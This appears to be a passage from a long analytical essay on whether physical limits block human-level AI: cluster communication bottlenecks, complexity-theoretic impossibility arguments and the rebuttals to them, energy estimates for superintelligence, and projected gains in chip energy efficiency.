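The brain, however, is very slow. Cannell's count of the steps it takes to recognise a scene implies that each step lasts at least 10 milliseconds. Light in a fibre travels 2,000 kilometres in that time. One of Cannell's readers considered a single two-square-kilometre chip. Light could cross it quickly enough to synchronise the whole chip at about 300,000 steps a second, compared with perhaps 1,000 for the brain.

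The speed of light therefore limits how much faster than a person a very large machine could think. It matters much less for thinking at a person's speed, unless the machine needs far more steps in sequence than the brain does. A language model with 120 layers and two rounds of arithmetic per layer needs 240 steps for each word or piece of a word. If the processors spend 9 microseconds exchanging results after each step, the delays add up to about 2 milliseconds.

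A second cost comes from work that has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a job is serial and N processors share the rest perfectly, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N).

Amdahl's law limits how much extra processors can speed up a job that is partly serial. If 1% of the job is serial, a thousand processors finish it 91 times as fast as one would. Adding another 99,000 raises the speedup only to 99.9 times, and no number of processors can raise it to 100.

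Amdahl's law alone doesn't support Dettmers's claim, because the speed levels off but never falls. For extra processors to slow the job down, they must create new work. If each adds a small delay c, measured as a fraction of the time one processor would need for the whole job, the total time is

s + (1 − s)/N + cN,

which is shortest when N is about √((1 − s)/c). Beyond that size, the machine gets slower. Dettmers wrote that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. He expected new kinds of network to allow another one or two orders of magnitude, and chips the size of a whole silicon wafer to give a further boost, but he thought neither would be nearly enough.

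How quickly the delay grows depends on how the processors communicate. One common method combines results along a branching tree, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines, much more slowly than cN. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that a different network layout could in principle remove even this growth.

The amount of data is often a bigger problem than the delay. In the simplest way to divide up training, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different text. The GPUs must then combine the changes they have calculated before any of them can start the next step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each GPU has to receive about two numbers for every adjustable number in the model, however many GPUs there are. If a developer adds GPUs but keeps the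 amount of text per step the same, each GPU does less arithmetic but receives just as much data.

Suppose that 1,000 GPUs spend 10 seconds on arithmetic in each step and then 0.1 seconds exchanging results. With 100,000 GPUs, the arithmetic and the exchange each take 0.1 seconds, so the chips are idle half the time. With a million, they are idle 91% of the time. Going from 100,000 to a million GPUs makes each step less than twice as fast, though the developer pays for ten times as many chips.

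Developers reduce this problem by splitting up the text, the layers of the model and the calculations inside each layer, all at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that once the network is the bottleneck, the useful share of each GPU's time typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times as many GPUs do about five times as much work. When delay is the bottleneck, ten times as many GPUs do no more work.

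Smaller pieces can also slow the work inside each GPU. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 accelerator, can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. It needs tables of about 900 by 900 numbers to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. With smaller tables, the circuits have to wait for data. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives further drawbacks of building highly parallel circuits, including software that is harder to write and somewhat more total work for the same task. The layout of the network is another constraint, and *MLSYSIM* (2026), a method for modelling AI infrastructure, treats it as separate from the overhead of the exchanges themselves.

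### Is there a largest useful cluster?

Dettmers gave no figure for the maximum size of a cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph provide the most useful test of his claim, because they calculate the size at which communication would stop a training run from growing. They assume a run lasts three months, since a longer one risks producing a model that is already out of date.

Their limit from delay follows from a short calculation, which Epoch AI sets out. A standard rule for efficient training is to use 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of a model's N adjustable numbers, or 20N in all. If the model processes B tokens between updates, it needs 20N/B updates, one after another. Each update passes through every layer forwards and then backwards, with two multiplications per layer each way, so L layers take 4L steps. If each step takes at least a time t, and the whole run must fit into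 a time T, then

N ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × L × t).

In a three-month training run with 4 million tokens per update, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per step, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2×10³¹ FLOP, and adding GPUs would not allow a larger run under these conditions. Moving data causes problems in smaller runs too, and Epoch AI expects GPUs to spend much of their time waiting in runs above about 2×10²⁸ FLOP.

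Dettmers is therefore right that clusters have a maximum useful size, at least for a given method and deadline, but that maximum is very large. Over three months, 2×10²⁸ FLOP is 2.5×10²¹ FLOP/s, more than twice Dettmers's own estimate for the brain. Reaching that rate would take about 1.3 million H100s running at full speed. The limit from delay is a thousand times higher.

This comparison somewhat favors large machines. Training is easy to split up because a model can process millions of words between updates, whereas a single mind following one train of thought has less work that can be done in parallel. A machine that needed 10²¹ FLOP/s to think at human speed might therefore run into communication problems at a smaller size than a training run does, but nobody can calculate that size without knowing how the machine would work.

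The training limits could also rise. The most promising change is to process more text between updates, which leaves fewer updates to do one after another. Beyond a certain amount, extra text adds little to each update, and researchers don't know exactly how that amount grows with the size of the model. If one result published just before the Epoch AI analysis holds, efficiency would start to fall at about 3×10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2×10²⁸. Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, if they learn as well as deeper ones.

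Better chips may help less, because delay has improved more slowly than any other important feature of GPUs since 2017. The H100's upper limit for efficient training is lower than the older A100's, because arithmetic speed increased more than memory and network speed between the two chips.

Communication may not be the main obstacle to larger training runs for the rest of this decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that training runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030, and The Decoder reports that the analysis found power and chip production to be bigger obstacles than communication delay.

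In 2021 a commenter on Byrnes's *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* sketched a machine that could reach 10²¹ operations a second. The design started from a start-up's analog chip, assumed that engineers could make it several times faster, and needed a million chips in 100,000 packages. The fastest supercomputer of the time already had 158,976 processors, so the number of chips was not outlandish. But the sketch leaves out communication, which was Dettmers's worry.

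Companies have since built AI clusters on that scale. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes Microsoft's Fairwater, a 450-megawatt design that joins "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs in one network so that they can train a single model together. Amazon's Rainier has nearly half a million of the company's own accelerators. If Fairwater had 300,000 GPUs, each only as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, its rated speed would be 6×10²⁰ FLOP/s, more than half of Dettmers's figure for the brain.

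Real programs run at much less than the rated speed. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises an argument against a hardware wall by the company's Dan Fu, says leading training runs reach about 20% of it. At that rate the 300,000 GPUs would deliver about an eighth of Dettmers's figure. Fu thinks better software could recover some of the unused 80%, though part of it is probably lost to communication, which software can't entirely remove.

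Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's large training clusters before joining a data-storage company, says that a training run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000. The work therefore divides almost perfectly among the GPUs, which is the opposite of the slowdown Dettmers described. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb for well-designed runs, and Dettmers may well have seen other programs that got slower.

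Lockwood nevertheless thinks AI no longer needs such large machines. In his experience, new hardware fails in ways nobody has seen before, so teams of specialists have to watch a large training run day and night. The run may also go wrong after weeks and leave a useless model. He believes OpenAI's largest model of early 2025 was disappointing for its cost, and that a reasoning model trained on a smaller cluster achieved more. He admits his account is partly extrapolation and opinion. If he is right, money and staff limit the size of clusters well before physics does.

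Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Lockwood estimates from OpenAI's prices that even its very large model needed only about 120 GPUs to answer a request. The server in Byrnes's original example would have about 130 accelerators, and the one in his corrected example about 13. The largest clusters of 2026 are thousands of times larger than these machines, so a limit on cluster size would matter only if human-level AI needed vastly more computation than Byrnes assumed, or if the computation needed grew exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

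## Claims that no budget on Earth would be enough

A larger budget makes up for low efficiency as long as the machine needs a fixed multiple of the resources the brain uses. A machine that uses a thousand times as much energy as a person on easy and hard questions alike is expensive but possible. But if each small increase in difficulty doubles the money and power needed, harder questions soon exceed any budget.

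Suppose n measures the size of a task, such as the number of facts a solver must consider. One method needs n³ steps and another needs 2ⁿ. For n = 10 they need about the same number, 1,000 and 1,024. For n = 100 the n³ method needs a million steps and the 2ⁿ method needs 1.3×10³⁰, which would take the supercomputer Frontier about 24,000 years at one step per operation. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle tasks ten times as large with the n³ method, but with the 2ⁿ method it could only go from n = 100 to n = 110.

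Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. If no such method exists, the problem is intractable. Showing that building or running a human-level machine is intractable would make a much stronger argument than Dettmers's, because it would count directly against the any-budget claim and would need no premise about how densely engineers can pack silicon.

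### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The machine finds one that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from typed messages whether a hidden partner is a person. Yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as what the answers are.

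Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, and nobody could build it. Suppose that at each point in a conversation the judge has ten sensible choices for the next word, which is a low estimate. After n words, the judge could have typed 10ⁿ different things, and the machine's table needs a reply to each. After 80 words, which take about half a minute to say aloud, the table would need 10⁸⁰ entries, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Making the memory a million times as dense would allow for only six more words. If the judge used 4,500 words in an hour, the table would need 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ entries.

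People hold hour-long conversations with 1.4 kilograms of brain, so conversation doesn't need a table of this size. They make up replies as they need them, from a much smaller store of words, facts and habits of reasoning. Block's machine shows that one method of conversing needs resources that grow exponentially with the conversation's length. To show that no budget on Earth would be enough, a sceptic would have to show that the same is true of every method available to engineers.

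In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the size of the table to defend the Turing test. He accepted that passing the test doesn't logically prove intelligence, because a big enough table would pass. But any table that fits in the universe covers only a tiny share of the conversations a judge might start. If the table had one entry per atom and the judge used 100 words, the share would be one in 10²⁰. A judge who chose questions unpredictably would almost certainly ask one that the table couldn't answer. Shieber compared this to an interactive proof, a method in computer science for becoming nearly certain of a claim by asking random questions about it. A machine that keeps passing must be able to produce answers that nobody stored in advance. That is good evidence of a general ability, although philosophers can still disagree about whether the ability amounts to intelligence.

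The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2011 that because the lookup table could pass any test of limited length, a sceptic can claim only that no program of a feasible size could pass, which is a claim about resources. He also considered the view that the table lacks a mind because it is exponentially large, while a compact program that gave the same replies would have one. He found this interesting but was reluctant to endorse it, because whether something has a mind would then depend on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth.

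On any of these views, the size that matters is far larger than any size at issue in the dispute over the brain's budget. Even a program that needs 10,000 times the brain's mass and power is compact compared with Block's table.

### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that places the impossible cost in learning. They grant that human thought may be a form of computation, and that a finished human-like program might run quickly. Their claim is that nobody can find such a program from examples of human behaviour in a feasible amount of time.

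They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as time allows. They define the engineer's problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, with these terms:

- **s:** a situation, written as a string of up to n bits that describes everything relevant.
- **b:** a behaviour, also written as a string of bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that people might show in situation s.
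- **D:** the distribution from which the engineer draws pairs of situations and behaviours, which fixes how often each pair turns up.
- **K:** the greatest length of program that the engineer has room to store.

The engineer must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a margin above chance. The margin can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer's probability of finding such a program can be equally small.

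This requires very little accuracy. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them, a random choice is right 1% of the time. If each situation is described in n = 1,000 bits and the program must beat chance by 1/n, it needs to be right 1.1% of the time.

Dr. Ingenia also has advantages no real engineer has. The examples contain no errors or bias, Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even with these advantages, building human-like AI from real data must be at least as hard.

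The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw pairs (x, y) from some distribution, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It must decide which of two cases holds, given that one of them does. Either an efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

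The argument then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that somebody has a fast learning method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and k as the limit on length.
3. Run the method several times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, the learning method will very probably have found one that clearly beats a coin. If none exists, nothing it finds will.

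Checking the best program's score therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance, and every step is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so the fast learning method can't exist either.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" and reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that working on language, reasoning and perception separately wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly learn the parts and join them, they could quickly learn the whole. They still hold that human-like AI is possible in principle.

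### Does the proof describe human behaviour?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes the main published objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy points out that D has two meanings in the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. The proof rules out a fast method that can learn from every such distribution, but not one that can learn from the human distribution.

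Some distributions are unlearnable. A computer could scramble each situation with a secret key and use one bit of the result as the behaviour. A short program containing the key would predict every behaviour, but to a learner without the key the behaviours would look like coin tosses. Trying every 256-bit key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. A method that had to learn from every distribution would have to break codes like this one. People don't choose what to say by encrypting the question, so a machine might learn to answer as they do without being able to break codes.

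Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one that is easy to make about SAT, a family of logic puzzles that ask whether a list of conditions can all be true together. SAT as a whole is intractable if the usual assumptions of computer science are right, but puzzles in which each condition mentions only two statements are easy. Knowing that a puzzle belongs to the family is therefore not enough to show that it is hard.

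Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that machines already do. The mathematics stays the same if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels such as "cat". The proof would then imply that machines can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition, yet neural networks learned to do this in 2012. By the same proof, Guerzhoy notes, it would be intractable even to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

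The proof does work for one version of AI-by-Learning. The paper's appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", and Guerzhoy accepts that no fast method can do this. But such a method would have to learn any pattern that a short program could produce, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this is infeasible.

According to Guerzhoy, the paper and a social media post by van Rooij both present it as significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. This restriction excludes some distributions that human behaviour could never follow, but it leaves in many others, including ones full of strings that no person would produce, so it doesn't close the gap.

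The objection also undermines the claim that the result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Dr. Ingenia has an easier job than a real engineer in having perfect data and an unlimited choice of methods, but nobody has shown that these advantages outweigh the added difficulty of having to cope with every distribution.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method better at some kinds of data than others. The assumptions in convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs but would be useless for breaking codes. Even if a blind search for human-like programs is hopeless, a method whose assumptions suit human behaviour might succeed.

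Another way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. People can follow complicated procedures, such as encryption, with pen and paper. But the procedure becomes easier to learn if the training data include their written steps. If the data leave out a secret key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result, so the machine's failure isn't evidence that it lacks human-level ability.

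Guerzhoy's objection, published in 2026 in the same journal as the original proof, seems decisive against the claim that human-level AI has been proved infeasible. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and someone could still believe on other grounds that human-level AI is infeasible.

van Rooij and colleagues do answer a different objection, that existing AI systems already seem human-like. They say that the resemblance breaks down under careful testing, as their theorem would predict. But the theorem's standard is only slightly better than chance, and a system can fail many careful tests while doing far better than that. A language model choosing from 50,000 possible words, for instance, predicts the next word of a human text much more often than once in 50,000 tries. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how costs grow as situations become more complicated,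 but it makes the failures of present systems weak evidence that the theorem applies to them.

The focus on growth is also a problem for the prediction about the next few decades. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that results of this kind mainly describe the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions. They don't establish how large a problem has to be before solving it becomes infeasible. Both 2ⁿ and 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰⁰⁰ grow exponentially, but at n = 10,000 the first is about 10³⁰¹⁰ and the second is about 1,000. The theorem doesn't provide the rate of growth or the size of the situations people deal with, and van Rooij and colleagues would need both to predict what engineers can't do by 2050.

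Practical experience also suggests that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to what AI can do. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if every NP problem were easy, while cryptographic codes have stayed unbroken. Codes are hard to break because people design them to have no pattern that a learner can use, whereas most other problems have such patterns.

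### What evolution had to solve

Children come to behave like people after a few years of experience, so the brain shows that human-level learning, like human-level thinking, is possible on about 20 watts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while Dr. Ingenia starts with only examples. But anyone who says that making human minds is intractable by any method has to explain how evolution made them.

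Guerzhoy (2026) describes a problem for arguments from intractability in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*. These arguments depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, and producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then the Earth produced them through an exponentially unlikely accident. If P = NP, the argument from intractability fails. Guerzhoy thinks that doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in the accident.

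It is logically possible that human intelligence arose by accident. In a large enough universe, such an accident may happen somewhere, and only the creatures it produces will be there to wonder about it. Evolution also didn't solve van Rooij's problem of learning to copy human behaviour from examples, since it never had any examples to copy. But van Rooij and colleagues also make the broader claim that nobody can automate the creation of minds. Evolution is a strong counterexample to that claim, although it had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals to work with.

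The philosopher Jerry Fodor based an older argument about computing resources on the frame problem, the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. If you move a cup, the coffee in it moves too, but almost everything else you know stays the same. A machine that checked every combination of beliefs would face a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of beliefs, and in general the problem is intractable. But Fodor didn't claim that people always solve it exactly. They often miss consequences, and a human-level machine could too.

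### If thought is not computable

Some arguments against AI would apply even to a machine with unlimited time and power. A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve it, however long it runs and however much memory it has. The best-known example is deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding is uncomputable. His argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent system of rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks mathematicians can see that such statements are true and therefore can't be following rules a computer could follow.

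If Penrose is right, no ordinary computer could reach human-level intelligence, however efficient it was, so the brain's 20 watts have no bearing on the question. A machine might still succeed by using whatever physical process Penrose thinks the brain uses, but its power needs would be a separate matter. Guerzhoy also sets apart the view that language isn't a computational process at all, which likewise doesn't depend on how much hardware is available.

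These arguments can't show that a computer would fail in a conversation of limited length, because Block's table is a program that would succeed. Someone who agrees with Penrose would have to add an argument about the resources required to claim that no real computer could succeed.

### The energy bill for a superintelligence

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, by Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, makes its argument entirely about cost. They consider a machine "significantly more intelligent than humans", a much higher standard than doing a competent person's work. Their estimate of its power draw is

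E = E_brain × f × G × s,

where the terms have these values:

- **E_brain = 12 watts:** the power draw of one brain.
- **f = 2.7×10¹³:** how many times as efficient the brain is as a computer.
- **G = 8×10⁹:** the number of human brains the machine has to match, which is everyone alive.
- **s = 3:** how far it has to surpass them, based on the human brain being about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

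Multiplying these gives 7.8×10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the sun's output. If the machine only has to surpass one person (G = 1), the result is 9.7×10¹⁴ watts. That is about 800 times US generating capacity, which they put at 1.2×10¹² watts, and nearly 50 times the world's total energy use.

Nearly all of this comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan base on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts. Scaling by neuron count gives 2.7 megawatts for a whole mouse brain and 2.7 gigawatts for a human one. The simulation also took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so Stiefel and Coggan multiply by a further 30,000 to match the brain's speed.

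The paper divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9×10⁸, but the answer is 2.25×10⁸, so every later figure is four times too high. With the correct figure, the brain's wattage makes no difference to the result, because the paper divides the simulation's power by 12 watts to get f and then multiplies f by 12 watts. The result is the power needed to run a very detailed brain simulation in real time, about 8×10¹³ watts, multiplied by G and s.

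A factor-of-four error hardly matters next to the uncertainty in the other inputs. In a preprint of Stiefel and Coggan's *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, G is 8 million, because they assumed that 1% of people spend a tenth of their lives planning and coordinating humanity's activities. The simulation also runs ten times slower in the preprint than in the published version, although taking eight hours to simulate one second fits the published figure. The preprint's total is 7.8×10²² watts, a hundredth of the published total.

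Neither value of G has much to do with being more intelligent than a person. A machine that solves problems no human can solve need not do everybody's work at once. The factor of 3 is just as weakly related to intelligence, since an elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as a person's.

Relying on simulation is a bigger weakness. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's biology but say that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They rule out clever programming as a shortcut and say that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". They also think their estimate is too low, because the simulation leaves out many processes inside cells. Their argument assumes that thinking needs what those processes do and that no simpler method could do it, but the paper doesn't show either.

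The same method gives an absurd answer when the roles are reversed. If a person takes ten seconds to multiply two decimal numbers, their brain uses 200 joules. Frontier could do 1.6×10¹³ multiplications with that much energy. By this measure, silicon is trillions of times as efficient as the brain, almost the same factor that Stiefel and Coggan find in the brain's favour. Both figures mostly measure the extra energy one system needs to imitate the other.

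Even the paper's allowance for a less detailed copy of the brain changes its conclusion. Stiefel and Coggan suppose that such a copy might be a thousand times as efficient as a full simulation, and say that this would reduce the problem without solving it. But a thousandth of their figure for surpassing one person is 9.7×10¹¹ watts, slightly less than American generating capacity. Correcting the division lowers it to about a fifth of that capacity. A machine that only had to match one person would need 81 gigawatts, about four times what Gartner expects AI servers to draw in 2026. Running it would be extremely expensive, but the world could supply the power.

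Simpler models of neurons reduce the figure much further. Simulating a whole brain would take at most 48 megawatts at the efficiency Senk and colleagues measured, less than a millionth of the power the detailed simulation would need. Nobody knows whether a brain made of such simple neurons would think. This question doesn't arise for AI systems that don't simulate a brain, and their power draw can be measured directly.

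Stiefel and Coggan think present semiconductor technology rules out superintelligence, but they don't believe it is impossible in principle. They suggest that a machine made of organic molecules, arranged on the same principles as living cells, might be efficient enough, and they invite readers to put better values into their equation. However large f is, it is a fixed multiple, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency would cut the energy needed a thousandfold, while the same gain would let Block's table cover three more words.

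## How fast hardware efficiency is improving

A thousandfold gain in efficiency is small by the standards of computing history. Between 1946 and 2000, the number of operations a computer could do per joule doubled about every year and a half, a trend called Koomey's law. That makes 36 doublings, or a nearly 70-billion-fold improvement. Progress has since slowed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a doubling time of 2.7 years after 2000, an improvement of about 29% a year.

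At that pace, silicon would still eventually match the brain's efficiency, unless it reached a physical limit first. How long this would take depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is right.

### What makes an operation cheaper

A chip uses most of its energy to charge and discharge its transistors and the wires between them. The energy lost each time is proportional to CV², the capacitance times the square of the voltage, as in Byrnes's calculation for wires.

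Smaller transistors hold less charge, so each switch uses less energy. The wires haven't improved in the same way, because their capacitance per millimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. A modern chip contains kilometres of wire, and by 2004 wires already accounted for about half the energy that chips used for switching. The industry's 2022 roadmap also expected little further shrinking, with the spacing between transistors falling from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037.

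Lowering the voltage used to be an especially good way to save energy, because halving it cuts the energy lost to a quarter. Those gains slowed because transistors never switch off completely. At room temperature, lowering a transistor's control voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the leaking current by at most a factor of ten. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for a working chip, a transistor that is on would carry only about four times as much current as one that is off. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Lowering that to 0.6 volts, as the roadmap projects, would save about a quarter of the energy. Some test circuits work most efficiently at 0.2 volts, which would save more than 90%, but according to one analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

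Engineers can also use shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and one for 16-bit numbers needs about 16 times as many. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that when engineers converted the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, its score fell from 85 to 84 on a broad test of knowledge and from 81 to 80 on a science test, and rose from 89 to 91 on a mathematics competition. But from 4 bits, engineers can halve the length only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

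Specialised circuits save energy because many arithmetic units can share the same control circuits. But even accelerators have a lot of overhead. Ho and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's H100 has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as the multiplication itself needs.

Moving data often uses the most energy, as Cannell argued. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses more energy than 500 operations, so keeping memory close to the processor and reusing each number can save more energy than improving the arithmetic circuits.

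### What the newest chips can do

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the best measured rate for accelerators, with 16-bit operations per joule doubling about every two years. In October 2024 the H100 could do 1.4×10¹² of these operations per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip 2.1×10¹². Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (updated during 2026) still gives roughly 40% a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that efficiency doubled every three years for machine-learning GPUs, or 26% a year, so the rate depends somewhat on which chips and number formats the analyst counts.

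Nvidia has since followed the H100's generation, Hopper, with Blackwell and then Rubin. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) cites the chip analysts SemiAnalysis as finding that 8-bit operations per watt rose by 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and by 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. The H100 does about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 2.8×10¹² per joule. The two increases imply about 4.2×10¹² per joule for Blackwell and 7.6×10¹² for Rubin.

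Chips do about twice as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 8. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second for the B200, a Blackwell chip. At 1,000 watts, that is 9×10¹² operations per joule. If Rubin also does 4-bit arithmetic twice as efficiently as 8-bit, it reaches about 1.5×10¹³ operations per joule.

From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, 8-bit efficiency rose by a factor of 2.7, or about 28% a year, which is closer to the slower of Epoch AI's two rates. A user who also moved from 8 bits to 4 would have gained about 52% a year. Efficiency may have stopped improving for longer numbers. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic about 3.5 times as fast as the Blackwell system GB200, but 16-bit arithmetic only about 1.6 times as fast. If Rubin's 8-bit efficiency is 83% higher than GB200's, it must draw about 1.9 times as much power,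 and its 16-bit efficiency would be about a sixth lower.

### Years until silicon matches the brain

If a chip's efficiency has to grow by a factor G and improves by 40% a year, it gets there in

ln G ÷ ln 1.4 years.

The table starts from Rubin's 7.6×10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, because Carlsmith thinks 8 bits would be precise enough to match the brain. The last column uses the slower rate, a doubling every three years.

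| Estimate of the brain's computation | FLOP per joule needed at 20 watts | Multiple of Rubin's 8-bit efficiency | Years at 40% a year | Years at 26% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 5×10¹² | 0.7 | none | none |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith, more likely than not enough) | 5×10¹³ | 6.6 | 6 | 8 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (Carlsmith, high end) | 5×10¹⁵ | 660 | 19 | 28 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (Dettmers) | 5×10¹⁹ | 6.6 million | 47 | 68 |

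The wait is longer when starting from 16-bit arithmetic. Meta's MTIA chip would need to become 24 times as efficient to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, which would take a little over nine years if efficiency improved by 40% a year.

By Byrnes's estimate, silicon has already caught up with the brain's energy efficiency, since Rubin delivers 1.5×10¹⁴ FLOP/s for every 20 watts. But a 20-watt share of an accelerator would not have enough memory to work as a brain. The B200's 180 gigabytes come to 3.6 gigabytes per 20 watts, well below the 100 gigabytes Byrnes allows for what an adult knows. A chip designed for 20 watts could have more memory and less arithmetic capacity, but it would then perform fewer FLOP per joule.

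The table also uses rated speeds. A program that ran at only 20% of the rated speed while drawing full power would need a further fivefold improvement in efficiency, which would take about five years at 40% a year. The actual shortfall would be smaller, because idle circuits draw less power.

### The ceiling for conventional silicon

None of these projections holds if efficiency stops improving first. Ho and colleagues estimate where that will happen by adding up the least energy an operation could need:

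energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V².

The terms have these ranges:

- **N:** the number of transistors that switch, and of wires that charge, for each 4-bit operation, between 30 and 3,000.
- **Q:** the energy per transistor switch, between 3×10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The low end is about ten times the Landauer limit.
- **c:** the capacitance of a wire per metre, between a tenth of today's value and today's value.
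- **L:** the average length of a wire, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres.
- **V:** the voltage, between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. They think there is a 50% chance that improvement will end by the time chips reach that level.

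By the same rule, the ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic is about 1.2×10¹⁵ operations per joule. Rubin would have to become about 155 times as efficient to reach it, which would take 15 years if efficiency improved 40% a year.

The gap to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would therefore close well before efficiency reached the ceiling, which is more than 20 times what that estimate requires. Whether the gap to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would close is uncertain, because the efficiency needed is about four times the central estimate of the 8-bit ceiling but almost exactly equal to the 4-bit one, and both differences are within the margin of error. The gap to Dettmers's 10²¹ FLOP/s would never close, because that estimate requires more than 40,000 times the 8-bit ceiling, and nearly 50 times what a 4-bit chip could achieve if every quantity in the calculation took its most favourable value.

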